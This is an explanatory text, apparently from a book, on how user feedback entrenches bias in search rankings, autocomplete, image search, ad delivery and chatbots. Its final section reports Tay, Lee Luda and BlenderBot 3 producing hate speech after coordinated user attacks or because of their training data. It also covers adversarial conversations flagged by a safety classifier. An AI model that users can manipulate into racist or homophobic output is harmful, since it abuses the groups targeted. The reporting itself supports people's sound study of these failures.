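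An engineer can estimate how likely users are to look at each position by moving results around. If an article gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 10 in fifth, users are about a quarter as likely to look at fifth place as at first. Joachims and colleagues spent a week on a live search engine for scientific articles swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. Their lowest estimate for any position was about 12 per cent of the figure for first place. A ranking trained on clicks corrected with these estimates then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live test.

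In simulations, a method that ignored a result's position hardly improved with more data, while the corrected method approached the quality of one trained on complete human ratings. The correction tolerated some error in the estimated chance that users see a result, but underestimating a small chance could harm the ranking. If 10 per cent of users see a result and the engineer assumes 1 per cent do, each click counts as 100 instead of 10, and a few stray clicks can push a poor result to the top.

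The evidence from large commercial engines is weaker. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested standard corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which had released records of 1.2 billion search sessions. The corrections reliably improved predictions of users' clicks but did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most of these methods on artificial clicks, so it remains unclear how well the methods work on real ones.

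Even a perfect correction for position would leave users' own preferences in the data. Suppose that half of those who see the man's profile click on it but only 40 per cent of those who see the woman's do, because they picture engineers as men. The profiles get 30 and 12 clicks, which the correction turns into 50 and 40. The man keeps first place, and the corrected clicks reflect users' prejudice more precisely than the raw ones did. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) acknowledges that its method removes only the effect of position. The usual tests may not reveal the problem. Of the 24 studies of feedback loops that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured only performance and not fairness. Click-through rate was among the most popular measures, and it can make a ranking that panders to a stereotype look like an improvement.

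Clicks also provide no evidence about a page that nobody sees, just as repayments provide none about applicants a lender has refused.

### Autocompletion

Search engines also learn from queries. When someone starts typing, the engine suggests endings, drawn largely from what other people have typed. Suppose half the people who begin a question about some group have ending A in mind and half have ending B, but the engine suggests only A. If one person in five accepts whatever appears, then out of every 100 searches, 20 go to A because of the suggestion and the other 80 split evenly, giving A 60 and B 40. In the log, A now looks 50% more popular than B, which seems to justify suggesting it. The gap stays at 60 to 40 unless more people start accepting suggestions.

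Popular questions can also be offensive, and a search log doesn't record why people asked them. Someone who types a hostile question about a religion may believe the premise, or may have heard it and want to check. In 2013 UN Women built an advertising campaign around real Google suggestions, such as "stay at home" to complete "women should". Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, cite research which found that racial and sexual minorities attracted more negatively framed suggestions than other groups.

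In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Observer* that Google completed "are jews" with "evil". Google removed the suggestion, and in 2017 it added a way for users to report other suggestions. Its policies now prohibit hateful, violent and sexually explicit suggestions, but people can still type those queries in full.

Blocking offensive completions can also do harm. Until 2012, Google offered no completions for the word "bisexual", apparently because the word appeared so often on pornographic pages. This made it slightly harder for bisexual people to find information about themselves.

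### Offensive results and organised manipulation

Google was much more reluctant to intervene in 2004, when the first result for "Jew" was an antisemitic website called Jew Watch. Campaigners petitioned Google to remove the site, but the company refused to change the ranking by hand and instead posted a note explaining the ranking. Google said that antisemitic writers often used the word "Jew" on its own, while other pages more often used "Jewish" or "Judaism", and that searches for those words gave ordinary results. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, accepted that Google had not intended the ranking.

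Bloggers then changed the ranking by linking the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article on Jews. Google treated links as a sign of relevance, so the article rose above Jew Watch. This tactic, known as Google bombing, had already made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". In 2007, Google announced that it had changed its algorithm to counteract most such campaigns. The episode weakens the argument that a ranking should stand because it reflects the web, since a few hundred motivated people could change the links it relied on.

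Search results are easiest to manipulate where there is little competition. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd use the term "data voids" for queries that few ordinary pages address, which lets extremists supply most of the answers. The man who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015 wrote that a search for "black on White crime" had led him to a white supremacist group's website. His account shows how searching for a racist phrase can lead mainly to pages by people who use it, though it can't establish that the search caused the murders.

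Safiya Umoja Noble discusses this case in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the book with establishing that search engines often reproduce racism and sexism. In her best-known example, a 2011 Google search for "black girls" returned a pornographic site first. By the second half of 2012, pornography no longer led the results for that search, but Noble found that searches for Asian and Latina girls still returned sexualised results.

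One defence of the old results is that most people who typed those words may have wanted them. Noble answers that a minority then has little control over the results for its own name, because everyone else does most of the searching and advertisers pay for the audience. Better click data would not settle this disagreement. A Black girl looking for something about her own life may be outnumbered by people looking for pornography, and a ranking that satisfies the most users will fail her even if it measures everyone's wishes correctly.

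Noble also discusses a 2016 case in which an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mostly pictures of Black women with natural hair. Many of the pictures came from articles that criticised this prejudice. The software had matched the pictures with nearby words, regardless of the articles' arguments.

By then Google had become more willing to change its rankings. In December 2016, after reports that a Holocaust denial page was the top result for "did the Holocaust happen", the company said it had adjusted its algorithm to favour more authoritative pages. In 2017 it told its human raters to mark down offensive or misleading results.

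### What image searches show

These striking cases came to light because someone noticed them. Systematic counts give a better idea of what an ordinary search returns, and most of these counts concern pictures of men and women.

Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three people label each picture. They dropped occupations with too few usable pictures and compared the pictures for the remaining 45 with US employment figures. The pictures were fairly close to reality, but they slightly exaggerated stereotypes and showed slightly too few women. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45 per cent women in its pictures. People whose gender matched the stereotype for the occupation also tended to look more professional.

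For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected a much larger set of pictures in August 2020, the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles. They scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Across the 685 occupations they could match with US census data, the average score was 0.15 in the images (57.5 per cent men) and 0.08 in the census (54 per cent men). The average gap was modest, as it was in 2013.

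They also found that pictures were more strongly gendered than text from Google News. This comparison is harder to interpret because the picture score is a share of faces, while the text score measures how closely a word is associated with words such as "he" and "she". The researchers stretched the text scale to run from −1 to 1. The result held when they rescaled the scores in other ways, but the census comparison is easier to trust.

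Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched for images of a "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, through a local internet connection. The share of men in the images was higher in countries with more gender inequality, and a second round in 52 countries gave much the same result. Men made up about 90 per cent of the images in Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and only 30 per cent in Belgium. The correlations with inequality in the two rounds were 0.47 and 0.50, so inequality accounts for at most about a quarter of the variation. Results for individual countries were also unstable, as the shares of men in the 30 countries included in both rounds, three months apart, correlated at only 0.60.

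Image results distort age as well as sex. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos and found that women looked younger than men on every platform they studied. In one set of Google pictures, female celebrities were 5.35 years younger than male ones, according to their birth dates. The US census shows no such age gap in the workforce. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, while Google's pictures showed the reverse. The age gap in the pictures was slightly larger for jobs with high status or pay, with correlations of about 0.1.

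None of these counts can distinguish bias in Google's ranking from bias in the pictures available to it. Kay and colleagues point out that a search engine can return biased results just by indexing biased material representatively.

### What skewed results do to viewers

Skewed image results matter more if they change what people believe or do, and testing that requires an experiment. Kay and colleagues showed people altered sets of results and found that this shifted their estimates of how many women worked in an occupation by about 7 per cent on average. Their estimates had been quite accurate beforehand.

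Vlasceanu and Amodio looked for a larger effect by choosing jobs that most Americans have no firm beliefs about, such as peruker, an old word for a wigmaker. They showed 130 people pictures in which either 90 or 50 per cent of the workers were men, then asked whether a peruker was more likely to be a man or a woman. Of those who saw the balanced pictures, 58 per cent chose a woman, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw the skewed ones. Participants who saw balanced pictures were also more likely to pick the woman when choosing between a male and a female candidate. The experiment shows that pictures can shape a new belief, but employers seldom hire for unfamiliar jobs, and participants were tested only minutes after seeing the pictures.

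In their 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues asked 423 people to look up 22 familiar occupations each, in Google Images or Google News, and upload a description. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples. All participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.06 stronger after image searches than after either news or unrelated searches. Participants chose which pictures to upload, so the difference reflects the combined effect of Google's results and their own choices. A test of unconscious associations gave less clear results. In the 2025 study, a similar experiment with 459 people found that image searches also strengthened age-related gender bias in beliefs and hiring preferences.

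People may not notice when image results are skewed. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise the skew.

### Whether the loop closes

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. They asked participants whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The participants answered "sad" slightly too often, 53 per cent of the time, and a model trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. New participants then worked with the model, giving their own answer before seeing the model's, and their "sad" answers rose from about 50 to 56 per cent. Working with other people did not have this effect, and working with an accurate model made participants more accurate.

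Another experiment tested a realistic stereotype. When asked for pictures of financial managers, Stable Diffusion produced images of white men about 85 per cent of the time. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the probable financial manager about 38 per cent of the time, up from about 32 per cent.

These experiments go from people to a model and back to people. To complete the loop in real use, the affected people would also have to click, write or publish differently, and the engine would have to learn from that. Kay and colleagues found some evidence for this further step, as their participants preferred pictures that matched the stereotype when choosing one to illustrate a job. But no experiment described here followed the same users and engine through repeated rounds.

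The effects measured so far suggest that the skew from this loop levels off. In the 2024 Google experiment, people uploaded descriptions that were 0.42 more gendered after image searches than after news searches, and their beliefs differed by 0.06, a seventh as much. Suppose that web pages and rankings add a skew of 12 points, and that users pass on a seventh of the skew they see to the next round of pictures. By the equation in the previous section, the total settles at 12 ÷ (1 − 1/7), or 14 points. This rough calculation relies on a single session. Years of searching could have a larger effect, or people could forget most of what they saw within a week.

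### What results should reflect

People hold three main views about what a search engine should show. The first, which was close to Google's position in 2004, is that results should reflect what is on the web. This limits a powerful company's influence over what people read, and gives an accurate picture to users who want to know what is online. But the company still has to choose how much links, clicks and raters' scores count, and organised groups can change the web that the results reflect.

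A second view is that results should mirror the world. By this standard, an image search for "person" should not return 90 per cent men in any country. The standard is harder to apply to occupations, because a search engine would need to decide whose workforce to use, and there are no official statistics for most queries. Mirroring the world would also keep showing young people the existing division of labour.

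The third view is that engines should correct for past inequality, for example by showing equal numbers of male and female engineers. Vlasceanu and Amodio's results suggest that this could weaken stereotypes. The same results are also an argument against it, because viewers treat the pictures as information, and seeing equal numbers of male and female nurses could give them a less accurate idea of who does the job. Kay and colleagues also found that people rated results higher when they matched the stereotype, so users may think less of an engine that corrects its results.

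Kay and colleagues don't choose between these views. In the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), Munson said he would feel better if designers at least knew the consequences and chose deliberately. Designers could reasonably base that choice on the purpose of the search. Someone researching the share of women in engineering needs accurate figures, but someone looking for a picture of an engineer for a school poster loses nothing if half the results show women.

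### AI-written answers

These arguments depend on a page having many results, so that a second or third picture can offset the first. Google now often places an AI Overview, an answer written by a language model, above everything else. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that many readers may not realise a machine wrote it. The audit found that the overviews appeared much less often for some queries, which suggests Google makes undisclosed editorial choices about when to show them.

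In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) checked 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When an AI Overview appeared with a featured snippet, a passage Google displays prominently, the two were inconsistent in 33 per cent of cases.

The sources behind the answers also vary with language. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Google produced overviews for about 97 per cent of the test queries in both Chinese and English. But only about 3 per cent of the websites that Google displayed as sources in either language appeared in both. The answers could still agree, since different websites can contain the same facts.

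These audits measured consistency, sources and how often answers appear, so they do not show whether the answers treat groups differently. It is also unclear how much users' past behaviour shapes the answers. According to the District of Columbia court, Google does not train its basic Gemini models on clicks and queries, but it does use "Search data" to train the model that writes AI Overviews. The plaintiffs did not establish what that data was or how much it mattered.

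## How online advertising sorts people by race and sex

Google and Meta choose which ads to show each person by predicting what that person will click, much as a search engine ranks pages. Advertisers also bid against one another, so who sees an ad depends partly on what other advertisers bid. If the software shows a job ad only to other people, a user can't find it by scrolling further, as they could scroll past a poor search result to a better one.

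### Targeting and delivery

Advertisers choose who may see an ad (*ad targeting*), and the platform then chooses which of those people do see it (*ad delivery*). Early criticism focused on targeting. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Ali and colleagues point out that such limits don't address delivery. The limits may even give the platform more influence over who sees an ad, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to it.

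*Skew* is a difference in make-up between the people who receive an ad and the people who were eligible for it. Researchers measure it using *impressions*, the number of times the platform showed the ad, or *reach*, the number of different people who saw it.

### The auction

Whenever a Facebook user's screen has room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who have targeted that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Ali and colleagues quote Facebook's explanation that the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated action rate and the ad's quality. As a formula:

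total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click or a job application. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that showing the ad will produce that result.

Suppose an employer bids 10 dollars per application, the ad has a quality score of 0.05, and the platform predicts that 3 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women who see it will apply. The ad is worth 10 × 0.03 + 0.05, or 0.35, when the user is a man, and 0.25 when the user is a woman. Against a rival ad worth 0.30, it wins the auction only when the user is a man. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women are online, 50 of them would apply if they saw the ad, but the 20 women among those 50 never see it.

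In real auctions, rivals' values vary, which makes the result less extreme. If the best rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40, the ad wins 75 per cent of the auctions for men and 25 per cent of those for women. Men then make up 75 per cent of the audience and 82 per cent of the applicants. If everybody had seen the ad, men would have been 60 per cent of the applicants.

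The audience can be just as lopsided when the platform predicts that men and women will respond at the same rate. Suppose that rate is 3 per cent, so the job ad is always worth 0.35, but shops compete harder to reach women. If the best rival ad is worth 0.30 for a man and 0.40 for a woman, the job ad again reaches only men. The employer could reach women too by raising its bid to 12 dollars, which would make the ad worth 0.41.

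### Arrest ads and coaching ads

The first well-known test of ad delivery examined the wording of ads. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google. She used 63 first names that, according to earlier studies, parents gave mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, advertised beside many of the names. Some of its ads were neutral, while others suggested that the person had an arrest record.

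On the Reuters site, between 81 and 86 per cent of the company's ads for the names DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine suggested an arrest, compared with 23 to 29 per cent for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. These names are at the extremes, and the figure was only 30 per cent for Aisha but 70 per cent for Brad and 81 per cent for Dustin. Across all the names, a Black-sounding name was 25 per cent more likely to bring up an arrest ad on the site with more ads. The wording had little to do with anyone's record. Sweeney's own name brought up an arrest ad, though she found no arrest record for it. Three women called Jill got neutral ads, though the company's database held arrest records under their names.

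Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, Google's software may have learned that people click more on ads mentioning an arrest when they appear beside Black-sounding names. Sweeney could not confirm this from her searches, because she saw only the ads and not the bids or clicks.

For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014), Datta, Tschantz and Datta built AdFisher, a program that controls many web browsers at once. It set the user's sex on Google's Ad Settings page to male in some browsers and female in others, sent all of them to job-related websites, and recorded the ads they then received. To avoid guessing in advance how the ads might differ, the researchers trained a model on part of the records to tell "male" browsers from "female" ones by their ads, then tested it on the rest. A career-coaching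 agency's ads promising large salaries appeared more often in the "male" browsers.

The experiment was randomised, so the setting very probably caused the difference. But Datta and colleagues could not say who was responsible. The agency might have targeted men or bid more for them, or Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click.

### The price of reaching women

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small careers website to advertise "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths) to all adults on Facebook in 191 countries. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Because the researchers ran the ad themselves, they could rule out an advertiser's preference for men as the cause. The gap was widest between the ages of 35 and 44, where men received 45 per cent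 more impressions. These counts understate the difference in the number of people reached, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men who saw it.

Women clicked on 0.167 per cent of impressions and men on 0.131 per cent, so the gap in reach did not arise because the software had learned that women clicked less. Women were also more active on Facebook than men, so they should not have been harder to reach. The gap did not vary reliably with national measures of women's education, employment or legal equality.

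Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, when the average suggestion was 45 cents, and the premium was concentrated between the ages of 25 and 44. Shops have a reason to pay it. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in their basket. The careers website paid about 12 cents a click for both sexes, but this also fits the price explanation, because the site had set the same maximum bid for everyone and would have lost the more expensive auctions instead of paying more.

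Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". The click rates also come only from people who saw the ad. If the ad could win auctions only for the women Facebook rated most likely to click, women's click rate would be high even if the average woman was unlikely to click.

Smaller tests in the United States gave similar results on other platforms. Among users whose sex the platform reported, women received 41 per cent of the impressions on Google's display network, 44 per cent on Twitter and 14 per cent on Instagram. Men did click more on Instagram, so price and predicted interest may both have contributed to the gap there.

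Ali and colleagues tested the effect of budget by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets between 1 and 50 dollars. Larger budgets reached a larger share of women, and because only the budget changed, it must have caused the shift. But this doesn't quite prove that rivals were bidding more for women. In the first auction example, where rivals valued both sexes equally, a bid of 13 dollars would also have reached women, by making up for their lower predicted response. Facebook's suggested bids are better evidence of how much rivals were bidding.

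For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. During 31 weeks of 2024, a campaign set to maximise clicks delivered 55 per cent of its impressions to men. A second campaign, set to maximise use of the agency's website, showed no consistent skew. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may explain its skew, but the researchers could not isolate the cause.

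In early 2025 they tried dividing the money equally between ads for men and ads for women. Under the click-maximising setting, men accounted for 49.9 per cent of the spending but received 52.2 per cent of the impressions, so an impression cost about 10 per cent more when the user was a woman. These percentages leave out people whose sex Google had not inferred. Excluding these people from a campaign is also a problem, because they may be more likely to be poor or non-binary.

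An employer may not be able to use this remedy. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate versions of their careers ad for men and women, Facebook rejected the ads because its policy forbade job ads that excluded either sex.

### The picture in the ad

The higher cost of reaching women cannot alone explain why ads reach men and women unevenly, because it would make every ad with the same budget lean towards men. Ali and colleagues ran pairs of ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience, so that both faced the same competition. An ad for a bodybuilding website reached an audience that was on average over 75 per cent men, while one for a cosmetics page reached an audience that was over 90 per cent women.

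The researchers then tested the parts of the ads separately. When the ads contained only a link and a blank picture, men made up 48 per cent of the bodybuilding ad's audience and 40 per cent of the cosmetics ad's. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back the large gap. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures about six and a half hours after the ads had started. Within an hour the audiences had almost reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

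This suggested that Facebook's software was reacting to the picture itself. To test this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. When all US adults were eligible to see the ads, the audience was about 60 per cent men for hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects and about 45 per cent men for stereotypically female ones. Viewers could not have responded to a difference they couldn't see, so the software must have analysed the pictures and predicted who would be interested.

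The experiment rules out clicks on these particular ads as the cause, but not clicks on earlier ads, from which the software presumably learned that men and women respond to different pictures. Learned click patterns and the content of the picture are therefore compatible explanations. The software recognises what a picture shows, and probably acts on it because of how people responded to earlier ads.

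### Job and housing ads

Few people would object to a bodybuilding ad that reaches mostly men, so Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. The ads again ran at the same time to the same eligible audience. Of the users who saw the ads for lumber jobs, over 90 per cent were men and over 70 per cent were white. Of those who saw the ads for janitor jobs, over 65 per cent were women and over 75 per cent were Black.

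Facebook reports where an ad's viewers are but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to upload an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. About 10 per cent of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas and could not be classified. For housing ads, the team also swapped the areas used for white and Black voters, in case people in one city preferred a certain kind of home. The estimated Black share of the audience still ranged from 51 per cent for one ad to over 72 per cent for others.

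The results apply to these particular ads, and lumber companies' own ads might reach different audiences. Facebook could also argue that the audiences reflected who had the right skills or wanted the job.

Global Witness's 2023 tests in several countries face the same objection. In the Dutch results described earlier, the receptionist ad went mostly to women and the chef ad mostly to men. A generally higher price for showing ads to women can't explain skews in opposite directions. But the tests compared different occupations, so they can't separate stereotyping by the platform from real differences in training or interest.

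Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had already designed a test that accounts for training in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They paired vacancies that had similar requirements but came from employers with different shares of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, for example, but according to figures cited in the paper, 98 per cent of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. They used neutral pictures in the ads, such as company logos, and ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn to three separate audiences.

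In all nine Facebook tests, the ad for the employer or industry with more women reached an audience with a significantly larger share of women. Eight of the nine LinkedIn tests found no significant difference. The ninth barely passed the threshold for significance, and one false positive in nine tests would not be surprising.

The LinkedIn result is less certain than the Facebook one. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from their county. LinkedIn withholds the county when very few people there have seen the ad, which left between 31 and 44 per cent of impressions unclassified in one set of tests. The two driver ads had fewer than 500 classified impressions each, too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 6 percentage points.

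The researchers had set the Facebook ads to reach people likely to act on them, as most employers probably would, so Meta could attribute the skew to that choice. When the researchers reran the ads with the goal of reaching as many viewers as possible, the gaps narrowed, but for each pair of jobs they remained significant in at least two of the three audiences. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

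Because the qualifications were similar, the competition was identical and the pictures were neutral, the most likely remaining explanation is that Facebook's software associates an employer or its website with the kind of people who have responded to it before. The design doesn't control for interest, and men may be more interested in Domino's than in Instacart. But in that case, job ads are still being shown to people based on the predicted tastes of men and women, not their ability to do the job.

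### Ads for colleges

People lose out when they aren't shown an ad for something good, but some may be worse off because they are shown an ad that others never see. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) uses the example of for-profit colleges in the United States, whose students default on loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Black students make up 25 per cent of enrolment at these colleges, compared with 14 per cent at public ones.

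The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and were not very selective. They advertised each pair on Meta to equal numbers of Black and white voters, inferring race from location. When the ads used pictures of campuses or logos, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The differences grew when the ads used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which tended to show Black faces for the for-profit colleges and white faces for the public ones. For Strayer University and Colorado State University, the gap was 7 percentage points in one test with campus or logo pictures and 11 in one with the colleges' own pictures.

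Imana and colleagues also compared ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment with ads for three other universities. In one test, the audience was 52 per cent Black for DeVry University's ad and 44 per cent Black for Colorado State's. The private university's ad had the larger share of Black viewers in all three pairs, and the gap was statistically significant in two. Some of the difference could come from how well people already knew each college, an effect the researchers could reduce but not remove. Meta's system for evening out ad delivery, which *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested, covers housing, jobs and credit but not education.

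The effect of faces also matters for advertisers who use image generators. The earlier tests showed that generators often produce a man when asked for a picture of an engineer or scientist. If the ad platform then predicts from the man's face that men will be interested, it could show the ad disproportionately to men, even though the employer asked for neither a picture of a man nor a male audience.

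Most of these experiments track who receives a particular ad, but researchers can also track which ads a particular user receives, as Datta and colleagues did. Recent work on TikTok goes beyond race and sex. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) audits advertising and the profiling of minors, and *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) examines whether the ads users see depend on how they interact with content and on the price of their device.

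### Relevance as a defence

Facebook's defence is that it tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. It has also told advertisers that relevant ads cost less to deliver. The defence has some merit. In the first auction example, 1,000 impressions shown only to men would produce 30 applications, while the same number split equally between men and women would produce 25, so an employer that insisted on an equal audience would lose a sixth of its applicants. Ali and colleagues accept that skew is not always wrong, and don't suggest that cosmetics companies should have to advertise equally to men and women.

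The defence is weaker for jobs and housing, because it treats an average as if it described everyone in the group. The 20 women who would have applied in the example were just as interested as the 30 men. They also have no practical way to discover what they missed. Ali and colleagues compare Facebook with newspapers and television, where an advertiser can pay for a broad audience and be sure of getting it, and a woman can pick up a magazine meant for men. On Facebook, she can't see or correct a guess that she would not want to work in a lumber yard. Google's settings page, which lists its inferences about the user, did not solve this problem either. When Datta and colleagues had browsers visit websites about substance abuse, the ads changed to include one for a rehabilitation centre, but the settings page did not change.

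Relevance also can't justify skew that comes from prices. Women who saw Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad clicked on it more often than men did, so by the platform's own measure it was at least as relevant to them. Yet fewer women than men saw it, apparently because shops would pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the code would not have revealed the problem in advance, because a regulator would have found only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

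Switching off relevance predictions for job ads would leave this part of the skew in place if the ads still competed with shops' ads for space. Ali and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead show job ads to a random sample of the people targeted, without an auction, or move them to a separate listings page that anyone can browse. A woman would find the lumber job on a listings page only if she had already thought of looking for it.

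## Chatbots that pick up abuse from their users

People influence search engines and ad platforms mostly by clicking, but they can influence a chatbot with anything they type. Current chatbots are built on language models, which are trained to predict text and reply by continuing the text they receive. Abuse from users can get into those replies in four ways. The developer may train the model on users' messages. The model may copy the tone or content of the conversation so far. The software may fetch live posts and web pages while it composes an answer. The developer may also train the model on users' ratings of its replies.

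Unlike copying and live reading, training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it can affect everyone who uses the next version. News reports tend to describe all three as a bot "learning" from its users, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong and how to fix it.

### Training on users' messages

A developer saves conversations and trains a new version of the model to produce similar text. If some messages are abusive and nobody removes them, the new version becomes more likely to produce abuse. This usually takes weeks or months, because the model doesn't change until the developer retrains it.

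The most famous supposed example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within 24 hours it was posting racist messages, Holocaust denial and praise for Hitler, as Motherboard reported. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of launch, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

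Microsoft had encouraged people to think that its chatbot Tay would learn from conversation. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its chats to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability, but it doesn't describe the vulnerability or say that Tay had trained on the attackers' messages. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no training, and the later posts could have come either from learning or from the data Microsoft used before launch. So the attack is documented, but the popular explanation that Tay learned racism from Twitter is a supposition. Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay before the launch.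 After the attack, it took the bot offline and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users.

Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, drew on messages mainly from users of other apps rather than its own. The start-up Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and withdrew it in January, after it had attracted more than 750,000 users in about 20 days. The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021) reports that Luda also used a racial slur for Black people and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them". The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) described the bot as "taught hate speech", which suggests that its own users were to blame.

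South Korea's privacy regulator found a different source of data: about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging service. Scatter Lab had collected the messages through two earlier apps and used them to train Luda, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The company also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed Luda to reply by selecting one of them.

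Many of Luda's replies were therefore sentences that a real person had once written to someone else. With this design, users can easily bring up abuse even if it is rare in the database. If one stored message in 100,000 were hateful, the database would hold 1,000 hateful messages. The software looks for a message that suits the conversation, so a user who asks about lesbians is much more likely than other users to get a hateful message about lesbians. The insults probably came from stored messages in this way, but the regulator was investigating privacy and did not set out to trace each one.

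Scatter Lab's chief executive first defended Luda as a work in progress that needed time to socialise. The company then apologised and promised an upgrade to prevent hate speech. The regulator fined it 103.3 million won, about 92,900 dollars, for breaching privacy law, not for discrimination. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court ordered the company in June 2025 to pay damages of up to 400,000 won each to people whose messages it had used, and the ruling is now under appeal.

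### BlenderBot 3 before and after retraining

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online for American adults on 5 August 2022. Three days later, Fortune (2022) described a screenshot that appeared to show the chatbot claiming Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Users of the public demo could not have trained it to say this. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) states that Meta would train on conversations in large batches and that the model was "not updated online". Nobody outside Meta can tell from a screenshot whether the remark came from the original training data, which included Reddit discussions, from a web search, or from the conversation itself.

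Meta left its chatbot demo running, and Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that, in feedback on 260,000 replies, users had flagged 0.11 per cent as inappropriate. That figure understated the problem. Paid reviewers who later rated a sample of the bot's replies judged 1.1 per cent inappropriate, ten times the share that users had flagged.

Meta later retrained its chatbot and published the results in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 227,637 conversations from August to November 2022. About a quarter were adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of their messages. Reviewers found 23 per cent of the human messages in the adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with about 5 per cent in the others.

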